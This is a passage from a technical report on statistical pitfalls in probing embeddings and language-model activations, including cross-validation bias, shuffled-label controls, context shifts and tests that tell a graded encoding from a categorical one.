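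We can estimate how much. Suppose someone labels n₁ foods "yes" and n₀ foods "no" at random, and the foods vary independently in each of D dimensions with a standard deviation of 1. In any one dimension, the averages of the two groups differ by chance, and the variance of this difference is

c = 1/n₁ + 1/n₀

The squared differences add up over the dimensions, so the squared distance between the centroids is about Dc. The projections within each group still have a standard deviation of about 1. The in-sample d is therefore about

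√(D(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

Because real embeddings vary unevenly, D should be an effective number of dimensions. The appropriate one is the participation ratio,

D = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

where the λs are the variances within the groups along each principal axis. If all the variances are equal, D is the full number of dimensions, and if one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, D is close to 1. In a space of 300 dimensions, if ten directions have a variance of 10 and the rest have a variance of 1, D is about 118. The formula follows from the same argument as before. A chance difference between centroids has a squared length of about cΣλ, but it tends to lie along the noisier directions, where the projections have a variance of about Σλ² / Σλ. Dividing the squared length by this variance gives Dc.

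When 206 of 1,032 items are labeled "yes" at random, the in-sample d is about 1.35 if D is 300 and 0.55 if D is 50. With 80 "yes" foods among 1,000, as in the earlier cross-tabulation, it is 2.02 and 0.82. An in-sample d that is large by Cohen's benchmarks may therefore contain no information about the concept.

Random levels inflate ρ in the same way. If 1,032 foods are randomly and evenly assigned to five levels, an axis from level 0 to level 4 gives an expected ρ of about 0.42 when D is 300 and 0.19 when D is 50. This correlation comes entirely from the anchors at levels 0 and 4. Levels 1, 2 and 3 would have roughly equal average positions on the axis, so ρ computed on those levels alone would be close to zero.

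### Estimating the true separation

Now suppose the labels are real and the true centroids are δ standard deviations apart. The chance differences add to the true one, so the in-sample d is about

√(δ² + Dc)

The chance differences also tilt the axis away from the true direction. New items are separated along the tilted axis only by the part of δ that lies along it, so the held-out d is about

δ² / √(δ² + Dc)

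These approximate formulas, derived for this report, assume equal noise in all D dimensions. For 206 "yes" items and 826 "no" items, they give the following values.

| True separation δ | In-sample d (D = 50) | Held-out d (D = 50) | In-sample d (D = 300) | Held-out d (D = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.44 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 0.88 | 1.68 | 0.60 |
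| 2 | 2.07 | 1.93 | 2.41 | 1.66 |

When D is 300, the in-sample d is nearly the same for random labels (1.35) as for a true separation of half a standard deviation (1.44). The held-out d is a much better guide to whether there is any separation, but it underestimates δ because the axis is inaccurate. Five-fold cross-validation lowers it slightly further, since each axis uses only 80% of the items.

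Multiplying the two formulas gives δ², so the true separation is roughly the square root of the product of the in-sample d and the held-out d. *Epicure* reported values of 0.84 and 0.58 for sour, so the estimate is about 0.70.

Neuroscientists often measure distances between noisy patterns of brain activity, and they have a more direct method for the same problem. *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances* (2016) explains that squaring the noise makes such a distance positive even when the true distance is zero. Neuroscientists correct this by estimating the difference between two patterns twice, from separate parts of the data, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. The errors in the two estimates are independent and cancel on average, so the dot product is an unbiased estimate of the squared distance.

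The gap between in-sample and held-out scores shrinks as the dataset grows, because c gets smaller. *Counteracting the overestimation of effect size in mass-univariate brain-wide association studies* found this pattern in real data. In-sample effects were largest in small samples, but they did not generalise, and the effects on test data were mostly negative. With 3,401 people, the in-sample and test effects differed only slightly.

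### Designing the folds

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher does the following:

1. Divide the items into k groups, or folds, usually five or ten, with the same mix of labels in each.
2. Set one fold aside and define the axis on the other folds.
3. Project the items in the remaining fold onto this axis and compute d or ρ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been the test fold once, then average the k scores.

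Near-duplicates should stay in the same fold. If lemon juice helps define a sourness axis and lemon zest is in the test fold, a high projection for the zest may reflect its resemblance to the juice. In *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018) showed that hidden subgroups of this kind, such as several measurements from the same person, inflate the accuracy of linear classifiers.

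Every choice that depends on the labels belongs inside step 2, including the layer, the strength of any penalty and the cut-off between "yes" and "no". Kriegeskorte and colleagues demonstrated the danger with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged them in one of two ways. They first used all the data to select voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) whose responses differed between conditions. They then split the data properly, training a classifier on half of the scans and testing it on the rest. The classifier identified both the type of object and the type of judgment with over 90% accuracy.

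The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected the voxels without using the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the type of judgment, and to about 75% for the type of object. So the finding about objects was real and the finding about judgments was entirely an artefact, though the two had looked equally convincing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues also checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 42% contained at least one analysis that was circular in this way. They don't think all of those papers reached the wrong conclusion, since the distortion may often be small.

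Choosing a layer by its test score is a milder version of the same mistake. With 206 "yes" items and 826 "no" items, a held-out d has a standard error of about 0.08. If a model had 40 layers with independent errors, the best layer would score about 0.17 on random labels. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure would be lower but still above zero. The usual solution is nested cross-validation, which chooses the layer by a second round of cross-validation inside the training folds and uses the test fold only for the final score. In simulations on pure noise in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, nested cross-validation stayed at chance for every sample size, while methods that let training and test data mix overestimated performance.

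Folds also need to be large enough for the chosen score. When two orders are unrelated, ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.07 for a fold of 206 items but 0.5 for a fold of five. An average of many such noisy values is hard to interpret, especially if some folds contain no items at the highest level. With a small dataset, it's better to use fewer folds, or to pool the held-out projections and compute a single ρ. Each fold has its own axis, so before pooling, the researcher should subtract the training items' average projection from the fold's held-out projections and divide by the training items' standard deviation within levels to make the folds comparable.

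Many researchers repeat cross-validation with different random folds. This makes the average less dependent on a lucky split but doesn't add items. One hundred repeats of five-fold cross-validation produce 500 scores, and dividing their standard deviation by √500 would give a standard error that is far too small. Even the five scores from a single run aren't independent, because any two training sets share three quarters of their items. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the general error of treating dependent observations as independent. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, he found it in 12% of papers and suspected it in another 36%.

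### Scores below chance

On random labels, a held-out score should average out at chance. Some designs push it well below chance instead.

Suppose a dataset has 50 "yes" and 50 "no" items, and a researcher holds out one item at a time. When the held-out item is a "yes", the training data contain 49 "yes" and 50 "no" items, so a classifier that always predicts the more common training label will answer "no". When the held-out item is a "no", it will answer "yes". Its accuracy is therefore 0%. *The Same Analysis Approach* (2017) credits this example to Ron Kohavi.

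Real probes can behave similarly. A logistic regression that finds little signal predicts something close to the share of "yes" items in its training data, and this share is slightly lower whenever the held-out item is a "yes". Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) tested this on random data in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. Logistic regression averaged an AUC of 0.23, where a fair evaluation would give 0.5. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which depend less on the overall share, both averaged 0.48.

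Larger folds reduce the bias but do not always remove it. If 30 items in two equal groups are split into ten folds, each fold has three items and can't contain equal numbers from both groups. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found that ten-fold cross-validation could give AUCs below 0.3 on random data when they pooled the predictions from all the folds. *Stacked Penalized Logistic Regression for Selecting Views in Multi-View Learning* (2018) includes a proof that also covers numerical labels. If a probe has no signal and predicts only the average of its training labels, its pooled predictions correlate negatively with the true labels unless every fold has the same average label.

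Parker and colleagues recommend computing the AUC separately for each fold and averaging. Another solution is to give every fold exactly the same mix of labels. If that isn't possible, Austin and colleagues suggest removing one training item with the opposite label for each item held out, which keeps the training mix constant. A centroid axis has no offset that depends on the share of "yes" items, so it avoids this problem.

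Cross-validation doesn't avoid a second problem, which affects weak signals in small samples. A blog post about *Classification Based Hypothesis Testing in Neuroscience* (2016) gives an example with two groups of 12 items whose averages barely differ. Removing four items from each group for testing pushes the averages of the remaining items away from those of the removed items. In one fold, the training averages were on the correct sides of the boundary but the test averages were on the wrong sides, so the classifier got only one of the eight test items right. A slightly negative held-out score for sourness would therefore suggest a weak signal or too few items, not that the embeddings encode sourness backwards.

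### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A permutation test gives a p-value without assuming that the scores are independent. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the entire procedure, including any choice of layer, and records the score. If b of B shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is

(b + 1) / (B + 1)

With 999 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. Standard tests are a poor substitute for shuffling. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* applied the binomial test and the t-test to cross-validated scores from 1,000 sets of simulated noise, and both gave false positives far more often than the intended 5% of the time.

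Shuffling the labels also makes an in-sample d usable as a test, because the d from shuffled labels is inflated in the same way. An in-sample d of 1.4 is impressive if shuffled labels give about 0.55, but not if they give about 1.35. If the dataset contains groups of near-duplicates, the shuffle should move each group's labels together.

The ordinary shuffle breaks every connection between labels and embeddings, so it cannot rule out that a correlated attribute, such as being a fruit, explains the result. A stricter test shuffles the labels only within each category, so that fruit keeps the same share of sour foods. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did something similar with the hidden states of two language models. Some positions in the text had higher success rates than others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position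 alone. Its control probes were trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes had higher AUCs, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they had detected more than position.

Control tasks address a different concern, that a probe may learn the labels itself instead of reading them from the embeddings. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, used wherever the word occurred. ELMo's training could not have encoded these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorising which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

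| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

All these scores come from sentences that the probes had not seen in training. The neural network still got 92.8% of the meaningless tags right, because most of the words in the new sentences had also occurred in the training sentences. Testing on held-out sentences therefore does not rule out memorisation when the same words recur. Selectivity can also change which layer ranks higher. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0).

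Later work questioned how to interpret these figures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that random tags don't resemble language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the embeddings as well as the probe, and low selectivity may only mean that words are easy to identify from their embeddings.

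In a static embedding of foods, each food occurs only once, so a probe cannot reuse a memorised label, and the control task becomes an ordinary shuffle of the labels. A more useful version would give all the foods in a family, such as citrus fruit or cured meat, the same random label. If an axis can predict these labels for held-out foods, similarity within families could alone explain some of its success on the real labels.

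A comparison with an untrained model is also worthwhile. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probing and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which standard analyses of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Sonthalia and colleagues' tests of untrained image encoders show that the problem affects ordinal axes too.

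### A direction that reverses during a conversation

These precautions all concern a single dataset. A direction that satisfies all of them can still fail when the context changes. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this happens for factuality in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

Researchers wrote yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave each to Google's Gemma 3 27B model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They trained a logistic probe on the activations at the answer to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. With no earlier conversation, the probe cleanly separated the two on held-out questions.

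The researchers then put a short conversation before each question, in which the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the model gave two wrong answers. The same probe now tended to score the non-factual answers higher. Perhaps the direction encoded which answer the model ought to give, and this had matched the truth only because the model normally answers truthfully. To rule this out, they added opposite-day examples to the training data and fitted a new probe that worked in both settings.

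The new direction also reversed. In one test, the researchers inserted a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, they used a role-play about chakras in which the chatbot eventually describes itself as a god. They measured the margin, the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over all the questions. The margin stayed roughly the same throughout for general science questions, but went from positive to negative for questions on the topic of the conversation.

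The model's answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing, and some of their other results support this. When two copies of a chatbot argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. It changed much less after the model wrote a clearly fictional story. The direction may therefore have encoded something like "true according to the current role". Held-out questions asked without a conversation could not have distinguished that from "true".

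The effect of steering could also reverse depending on the context. Pushing the activations along a related direction, measured just before the answer, made the model more likely to answer "yes" with no earlier conversation and more likely to answer "no" after the one about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, steering had the intended effect.

The study covers only a few conversations, chosen because they were likely to change the model's answers. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter version. Only the opposite-day result replicated in Qwen3 14B, because that model was unreliable on the harder questions even without a conversation. Static embeddings can't reverse this way because they don't depend on context, but for activations, a held-out score applies only to the kinds of context in the test data.

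### Probes that fail on new corpora

A change of source can do similar damage. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) tried to predict how well people write in a foreign language, which is a graded concept. Their data included 6,049 essays in seven languages from nine collections, or corpora. Each essay had a level on the standard European scale, from A1 for beginners to C2. They merged C1 and C2, leaving five levels, because C2 was rare outside two of the corpora.

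They fitted five types of probe to the activations of seven embedding models and tested each in two ways. In the first test, they held out 20% of the essays at random, so the training data contained essays from every corpus. In the second, they held out a whole corpus at a time. For comparison, they trained a model on three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The table gives the scores for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, averaged over layers. The measure is quadratic-weighted kappa, as in *CG-Probes*.

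| Probe | Assumption about the levels | Essays from the same corpora | Essays from a new corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | In order along a line, with equal steps | 0.630 | 0.323 |
| Ordinal regression | In order along a line, with steps of any size | 0.665 | 0.365 |
| Logistic regression | A separate linear score for each level, in no set order | 0.659 | 0.381 |
| Neural network, one output | In order, but not necessarily along a line | 0.675 | 0.395 |
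| Neural network, one output per level | No set order and no line | 0.674 | 0.396 |
| Surface features only | – | 0.446 | 0.336 |

Every probe did far better than the surface features on essays from the same corpora, but on a new corpus linear regression did slightly worse than the surface features and the other probes did only a little better. Across all seven models, the average score fell by more than a third, from 0.587 to below 0.38. Choosing the best layer for each probe raises this model's scores to as much as 0.734 on the same corpora and 0.497 on new ones, but the researchers used the test scores to choose those layers.

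Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of each corpus, such as its language, topics and grading method. The uneven mix of levels would have made this easy. In the Italian corpus, for example, 775 of the 806 essays are at A2 or B1, so a probe could do well there just by detecting Italian. A probe that uses this shortcut still scores well on a random split, because the test essays come from the same corpora as the training essays.

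This doesn't prove that the models lack a general direction for proficiency. The corpora's levels came from different sources, including exam ratings, comparisons by crowdsourced judges and the course a student was taking, so even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some of them. The surface features also lost about a quarter of their score on new corpora, which suggests that part of the drop comes from the data rather than the embeddings. But the high scores on familiar corpora were not good evidence of a general direction.

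Those scores are also weak evidence about the shape of the encoding. Ordinal regression works well only if the levels are in order along a line, while logistic regression would also work if they formed separate clusters in no particular order. The two scored 0.665 and 0.659 on essays from the same corpora. If a researcher had tried only one of them, the result would have looked like support for the shape that probe assumes.

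High held-out values of d and ρ show that a direction generalises to similar items, but not whether the projections along it rise steadily from level to level or jump once. Cross-validation removes only the part of a score that comes from fitting chance differences, so a step can still produce a high ρ on held-out items.

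## Telling a gradient from a step

A gradient and a step can produce the same d. Suppose foods are equally common at five levels of sourness, levels 3 and 4 count as "yes", and projections vary around each level's average with a standard deviation of 1. Both encodings in this table are invented.

| | Gradient | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Average projections, levels 0 to 4 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1.18, 1.18 |
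| Cohen's d between "yes" and "no" foods | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Correlation with level, all foods | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Correlation with level, "no" foods only | 0.38 | 0 |
| Correlation with level, "yes" foods only | 0.24 | 0 |

These are Pearson correlations, which are easier to calculate here than Spearman's ρ and similar in size.

The gradient has the higher overall correlation, but a step of 1.83 would match it. Such a step would normally have a d of 1.83 too, which would distinguish it from the gradient, whose d is 1.18. But if the yes/no labels come from a separate question, and 15% of the "yes" labels and 10% of the "no" labels are wrong, the step's d also falls to 1.18, and neither d nor the correlation distinguishes the two.

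The last two rows are more useful. Inside each group, the correlation for a step is zero however tall the step is.

### Order within each group

A researcher can project held-out foods onto the yes/no axis and compute ρ between projection and level separately for the "no" foods and the "yes" foods. ρ should be positive in both groups if the encoding is graded and zero in both if it is binary. A positive ρ only among the "yes" foods suggests a threshold followed by a rise.

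Psychologists have run a similar test on people. *Moving away from deficiency models* describes an experiment with sounds that ranged from "beach" to "peach" in voice onset time, the delay between the lips opening and the vocal cords starting to vibrate. Listeners clicked on a picture of the word they heard while the researchers tracked their eyes. Even when they chose the beach, they looked at the peach more with a 10-millisecond delay than with none, so their response was graded within a single category.

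Each group covers only part of the scale, so the correlations are small and easy to miss. A researcher needs about 53 "no" foods and 131 "yes" foods for an 80% chance of detecting the gradient in the table at the 5% level. With 20 very sour foods, a non-significant ρ is almost no evidence that the gradient is absent.

A misplaced cut-off causes the opposite error. If the step is between levels 2 and 3 but the labels also count level 2 as "yes", the "yes" group contains foods from both sides of the step. The correlation in that group is 0.42, which is higher than a true gradient gives in a group of three levels. The researcher should repeat the test at every cut-off that leaves at least two levels in each group. If the step is at one of these cut-offs, both correlations will be zero only at that cut-off.

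Separate clusters at the corners of a regular simplex can also look like a step, because they produce a single jump on the yes/no axis. A correlation of zero within the groups means that this axis has no information about degree, though another axis might.

### Middle levels left out of the axis

An axis from level 0 to level 4 avoids this problem, since the foods at levels 1, 2 and 3 have no influence on it. The researcher defines the axis on the training folds, averages the held-out projections at each level, and converts each average to a relative position:

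r(k) = (m(k) − m(0)) / (m(4) − m(0))

The three middle levels fall at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 in a linear gradient, and in order between 0 and 1 in any graded encoding. They fall at 0, 0 and 1 in the example's step. With equally spaced clusters, all three fall at 0.5.

The averages for levels 0 and 4 must also come from held-out foods. Among the foods used to fit the axis, chance differences push these two groups further apart, which makes the middle levels look more central than they are. With 100 foods at each end and 50 effective dimensions, the formulas for in-sample and held-out separation imply that the step of 1.18 would put the middle levels at 0.21, 0.21 and 0.79. With 300 dimensions, they would be at 0.41, 0.41 and 0.59, and the step would be hard to recognise.

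Labelling errors can still make a step look like a gradient, because the average at a level can mix foods from both sides of the step. Speech researchers face a similar problem. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* explains that a listener's average responses can change gradually from one sound to the other because the categories are graded, or because the responses vary from trial to trial.

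The spread of the projections can help tell a step from a gradient. A step of height h adds h²p(1 − p) to the variance at a level where a share p of the foods is above the step. If half the foods are above the step, a step of 3 raises the standard deviation at that level from 1 to 1.80, which is easy to see. A step of 1.18 raises it only to 1.16, which would take a couple of hundred foods at that level alone to detect.

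### A line, a step and free averages

More formally, a researcher can fit three models to the training projections and compare how well they predict the held-out ones. The first is a line, with a slope and an intercept. The second is a step, with two values and a boundary, which the researcher also chooses on the training folds. The third has a separate average for each level and is the benchmark because it can take any shape. These are the expected squared errors for the two encodings in the example, ignoring errors in estimating the models.

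| Model | If the encoding is the gradient | If the encoding is the step |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Step | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| One average per level | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the line matches the benchmark and beats the step, the encoding is close to a linear gradient. If the step matches the benchmark and beats the line, the encoding is close to binary. If the benchmark beats both, neither description is right. The benchmark is at a slight disadvantage because it has more numbers to estimate, which adds about 0.05 to its error with 100 training foods, compared with 0.02 for the line.

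The differences are small because most of the error is noise that no model can predict. Detecting them reliably takes roughly 250 held-out foods if the encoding is the gradient and 400 if it is the step.

A good fit for the step also doesn't exclude a graded encoding with unequal increments. Averages of 0, 0.5, 1, 7 and 8 rise at every level, but a step fits them much better than a line does. Isotonic regression is a fairer comparison because it lets the averages rise by any amount from one level to the next, but not fall. The step is a special case of isotonic regression, so the evidence favours a graded encoding only if isotonic regression predicts held-out foods better than the step does.

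### Directions between neighbouring levels

All the tests so far reduce each food to one number. A researcher can instead subtract each level's centroid from the next level's and compare the directions of the four displacements.

If the encoding is a gradient along one direction, the displacements between consecutive centroids all point the same way, with a cosine similarity of 1. If five centroids are evenly spaced around a half circle, each displacement turns 45° from the one before, for a cosine of 0.71. If they are at the corners of a regular simplex, the turn is 120° and the cosine is −0.5. If the encoding is binary, only the displacement across the boundary is real, and the other three are noise.

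The estimated centroid of level 1 is the end of the first displacement and the start of the second, so an error in it shifts the two in opposite directions. Pure noise therefore gives a cosine of about −0.5, the same as a simplex. Even a perfect gradient can give a negative cosine. With levels half a standard deviation apart, 100 foods at each level and 50 effective dimensions, the expected value is about −0.2.

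Estimating neighbouring displacements from different halves of the foods at each level removes this bias. The cosine for the same gradient is then still low, at 0.11, but two estimates of a single displacement, one from each half, also have a cosine of only 0.11. The displacements therefore agree as well as their accuracy allows. The figure to report is the ratio of the two cosines, although it is meaningless when the agreement between halves is close to zero.

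### Four contrasts in concreteness

A related approach is to train a probe at each boundary and compare the accuracies. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026), a University of Manchester study, did this for the concreteness of language. The researchers used human ratings to build four balanced sets of prompts. One set contrasted the abstract and concrete extremes, and the other three contrasted neighbouring ratings at the abstract end, in the middle and at the concrete end of the scale. The researchers then trained linear probes on each layer of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes.

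The probes separated the extremes with high accuracy even in shallow layers. The middle contrast was consistently the easiest of the finer contrasts, and the one at the abstract end was consistently the hardest. Accuracy rose quickly over the early layers, peaked in the middle layers and declined in the later ones.

The high accuracy on the extremes fits either a gradient or a step, so the finer contrasts are more informative. If the ratings were perfect, a single step in the middle of the scale would leave the probes at chance at both ends, so neither end would be consistently easier. The stable difference between the ends is therefore some evidence that the models encode more than one boundary.

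The advantage of the middle contrast fits a gradient that is steepest in the middle, but also a step blurred by imperfect ratings. If the share of concrete items rises from nearly 0% at the lowest ratings to nearly 100% at the highest, it may well change fastest in the middle. The rating scale could also be the cause, since a half-point difference may mean more in the middle than at the ends.

Probes trained separately on each contrast can use different directions, so good accuracy on every contrast would not establish one graded axis. A direct test would build an axis from the extremes alone and use it to score the finer contrasts. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026) builds a suitable axis by comparing a language model's activations for nouns with high and low concreteness ratings. Its method finds the directions that separate the two groups most strongly across all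 the layers, and can keep just the strongest.

### Testing for two humps

A researcher can also ignore the levels and look for two humps in the distribution of all the projections. Two equally large groups produce two humps only if they are more than two standard deviations apart, so neither encoding in the example would produce them.

*The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) introduced the standard test. It compares the data's cumulative curve, which gives the share of items at or below each value, with the closest cumulative curve that a single-humped distribution can have. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the two curves. To get a p-value, the researcher compares the dip with those of random samples from a uniform distribution, which is flat and therefore the hardest single-humped distribution to tell apart from one with two humps.

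This choice makes the test cautious. Maechler's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, describes two groups of 50 items whose averages are three standard deviations apart. The test usually finds no significant evidence of two humps. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* applied the test to 22,283 genes, with 200 measurements of each. Only eight genes had a dip above the 5% critical value of 0.037, whereas about 1,100 would have exceeded it by chance if all the genes had followed uniform distributions. In the same data, 1,596 genes passed the recommended cut-off on a bimodality index, which fits two normal curves to the data and measures how far apart they are.

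Another common measure, the bimodality coefficient, has the opposite weakness. In a large sample it equals

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

where skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is and kurtosis measures how heavy its tails are. Values above 5/9, the value for a uniform distribution, supposedly indicate two humps. But an exponential distribution, which has a single peak at zero and a long tail, has a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9, so it also scores exactly 5/9. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give an example of a skewed distribution with one hump that scores higher than a similar distribution with two. They recommend using the coefficient together with the dip test and looking more closely when the two disagree. Sourness could easily produce this error, because most foods are not sour and a few are very sour.

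### Taxometric analysis

Psychologists have a similar problem with diagnoses. Autism, for example, could be a distinct category or the extreme end of traits that vary continuously across the population. Taxometric analysis tests this by checking how several measurements of each person, called indicators, vary together. Its name comes from "taxon", a term for a naturally distinct category.

The method relies on a simple fact about mixtures. Suppose two indicators are unrelated among people with a condition and also among people without it, but both are higher on average in the first group. In a sample where a share p of the people have the condition, the covariance of the indicators is

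p(1 − p) × Δ₁ × Δ₂

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the groups' averages. This is largest when p is one half and zero when everyone belongs to the same group. If the condition is only a matter of degree, there is no such point where two groups mix. *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder* describes the three procedures that researchers most often use.

| Procedure | Calculation | Sign of a category |
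|---|---|---|
| MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut) | Sort people by one indicator, cut the order at successive points, and compare the average of another indicator above and below each cut | The difference peaks |
| MAXEIG (maximum eigenvalue) | Sort people by one indicator, move a window along the order, and measure how strongly the other indicators vary together inside it | The measure peaks |
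| L-Mode (latent mode) | Combine all the indicators into one score and plot its distribution | The plot has two humps |

Real curves are rarely clear enough to judge by eye, so researchers compare them with simulations. In *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, the researchers generated two artificial populations of 100,000, one with two categories and one with a continuous dimension. Both had the same skewness and correlations as the real data. The researchers drew 100 samples from each population, calculated the curves, and measured how far the real curve was from each set. The comparison curve fit index is

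CCFI = distance from dimensional curves / (distance from dimensional curves + distance from categorical curves)

For example, distances of 0.06 and 0.02 give a CCFI of 0.75, which favours a category. According to *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, values between 0.4 and 0.6 are ambiguous.

The simulations have changed the field's results. In *Dimensions over categories*, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020) reviewed 317 findings that used the index, and those supporting a dimension outnumbered those supporting a category five to one. After adjusting for subject matter, they found that studies using the index were 4.88 times as likely to support a dimension as studies without it. They infer that many of the earlier categories were spurious. A histogram of projections should be read with the same caution and compared with a simulated gradient that has the same skewness.

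Taxometric analysis would be difficult to apply to embeddings. Under the usual requirements, given in *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity*, an indicator should separate the supposed groups with a d of at least 1.25 and correlate with the other indicators much less within each group than overall. The example's d of 1.18 is slightly too low. Projections onto several sourness axes in one embedding space would also share much of their noise. Axes from separately trained embeddings would be better indicators, though training on the same recipes could still give them common errors.

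### How the choice of items creates or hides humps

The choice of items can matter more than the choice of test. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated a normally distributed trait with no categories, measured by three noisy indicators. Anyone above the 99th percentile received a diagnosis. A random sample of 1,000 people would contain only about ten with a diagnosis, so the simulated researchers also recruited 1,000 diagnosed people and merged the two samples.

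The merged data looked strongly categorical. Across 1,000 simulations, the median CCFI was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.80. A method that fits normal curves to the indicators also selected two groups over one. When Toffalini and colleagues instead drew all 2,000 people from the general population, the median CCFI fell to 0.47 and the same method selected one group.

Published studies follow the same pattern. Toffalini and colleagues reviewed 85 taxometric analyses of autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), dyslexia and language impairment. Of the 31 analyses that had merged samples, or probably had, 20 found a category, compared with only 8 of the other 54.

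Adding very sour foods to a dataset makes the same change. The extra foods help estimate the axis and the average at level 4, but they can also create a second hump. The test for humps therefore needs a representative sample of foods, even if the other tests include the extra foods.

Sampling can hide humps too. A binary encoding whose groups are 2.5 standard deviations apart has two humps if half the foods are sour, but only one if 8% are. Even with a representative sample, a linear encoding can have two humps if few foods in the world are moderately sour.

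### Categorical perception in language models

An encoding can also combine a gradient with a step. This possibility comes up in speech research on categorical perception, in which people perceive a continuous range as separate categories. Researchers usually test for it by asking people to label sounds on a scale from, say, "da" to "ta", and to tell pairs of sounds apart. Perception is categorical if people distinguish sounds from different categories well but equally different sounds from the same category poorly. As *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* notes, people can still hear some differences within a category, so one long-standing view is that they have access to both the category and the differences within it.

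In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for this combination in how language models represent numbers. Numbers have known magnitudes, but their written form gains a digit at 10 and another at 100. Cacioli tested six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters.

For the boundary at 10, Cacioli put each number from 4 to 20 into four sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed" and averaged the model's activations over the sentences. This gave one vector for each number at each layer. Cacioli then calculated the distance between every pair of vectors and compared these distances with five sets of predictions. The last two columns give two examples, using natural logarithms.

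| Hypothesis | Predicted distance between two numbers | 8 and 9 | 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The difference between them | 1 | 1 |
| Continuous | The difference between their logarithms | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Categorical | 1 if they are on different sides of the boundary, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | The continuous distance, plus 1 across the boundary | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Multiplicative | The continuous distance, multiplied by a constant across the boundary (here 2) | 0.12 | 0.21 |

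Cacioli's main comparison tested the continuous hypothesis against the additive one by computing Spearman's ρ between the real distances and those each hypothesis predicted. The table gives the advantage of the additive hypothesis, averaged over the 15 to 23 layers in each model's main analysis. Negative values mean the continuous hypothesis did better.

| Model | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 | Hot/cold boundary |
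|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.319 | −0.062 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.032 | 0.305 | −0.069 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.060 | 0.268 | −0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 0.063 | 0.279 | −0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.035 | 0.162 | −0.009 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | −0.039 |

At 10 and 100, the additive hypothesis did better in every one of these layers. At 15, where the number of digits doesn't change, the continuous hypothesis did better in all six models. At 150, the additive hypothesis did better by only 0.012 to 0.042, which might be a remnant of the effect at 100.

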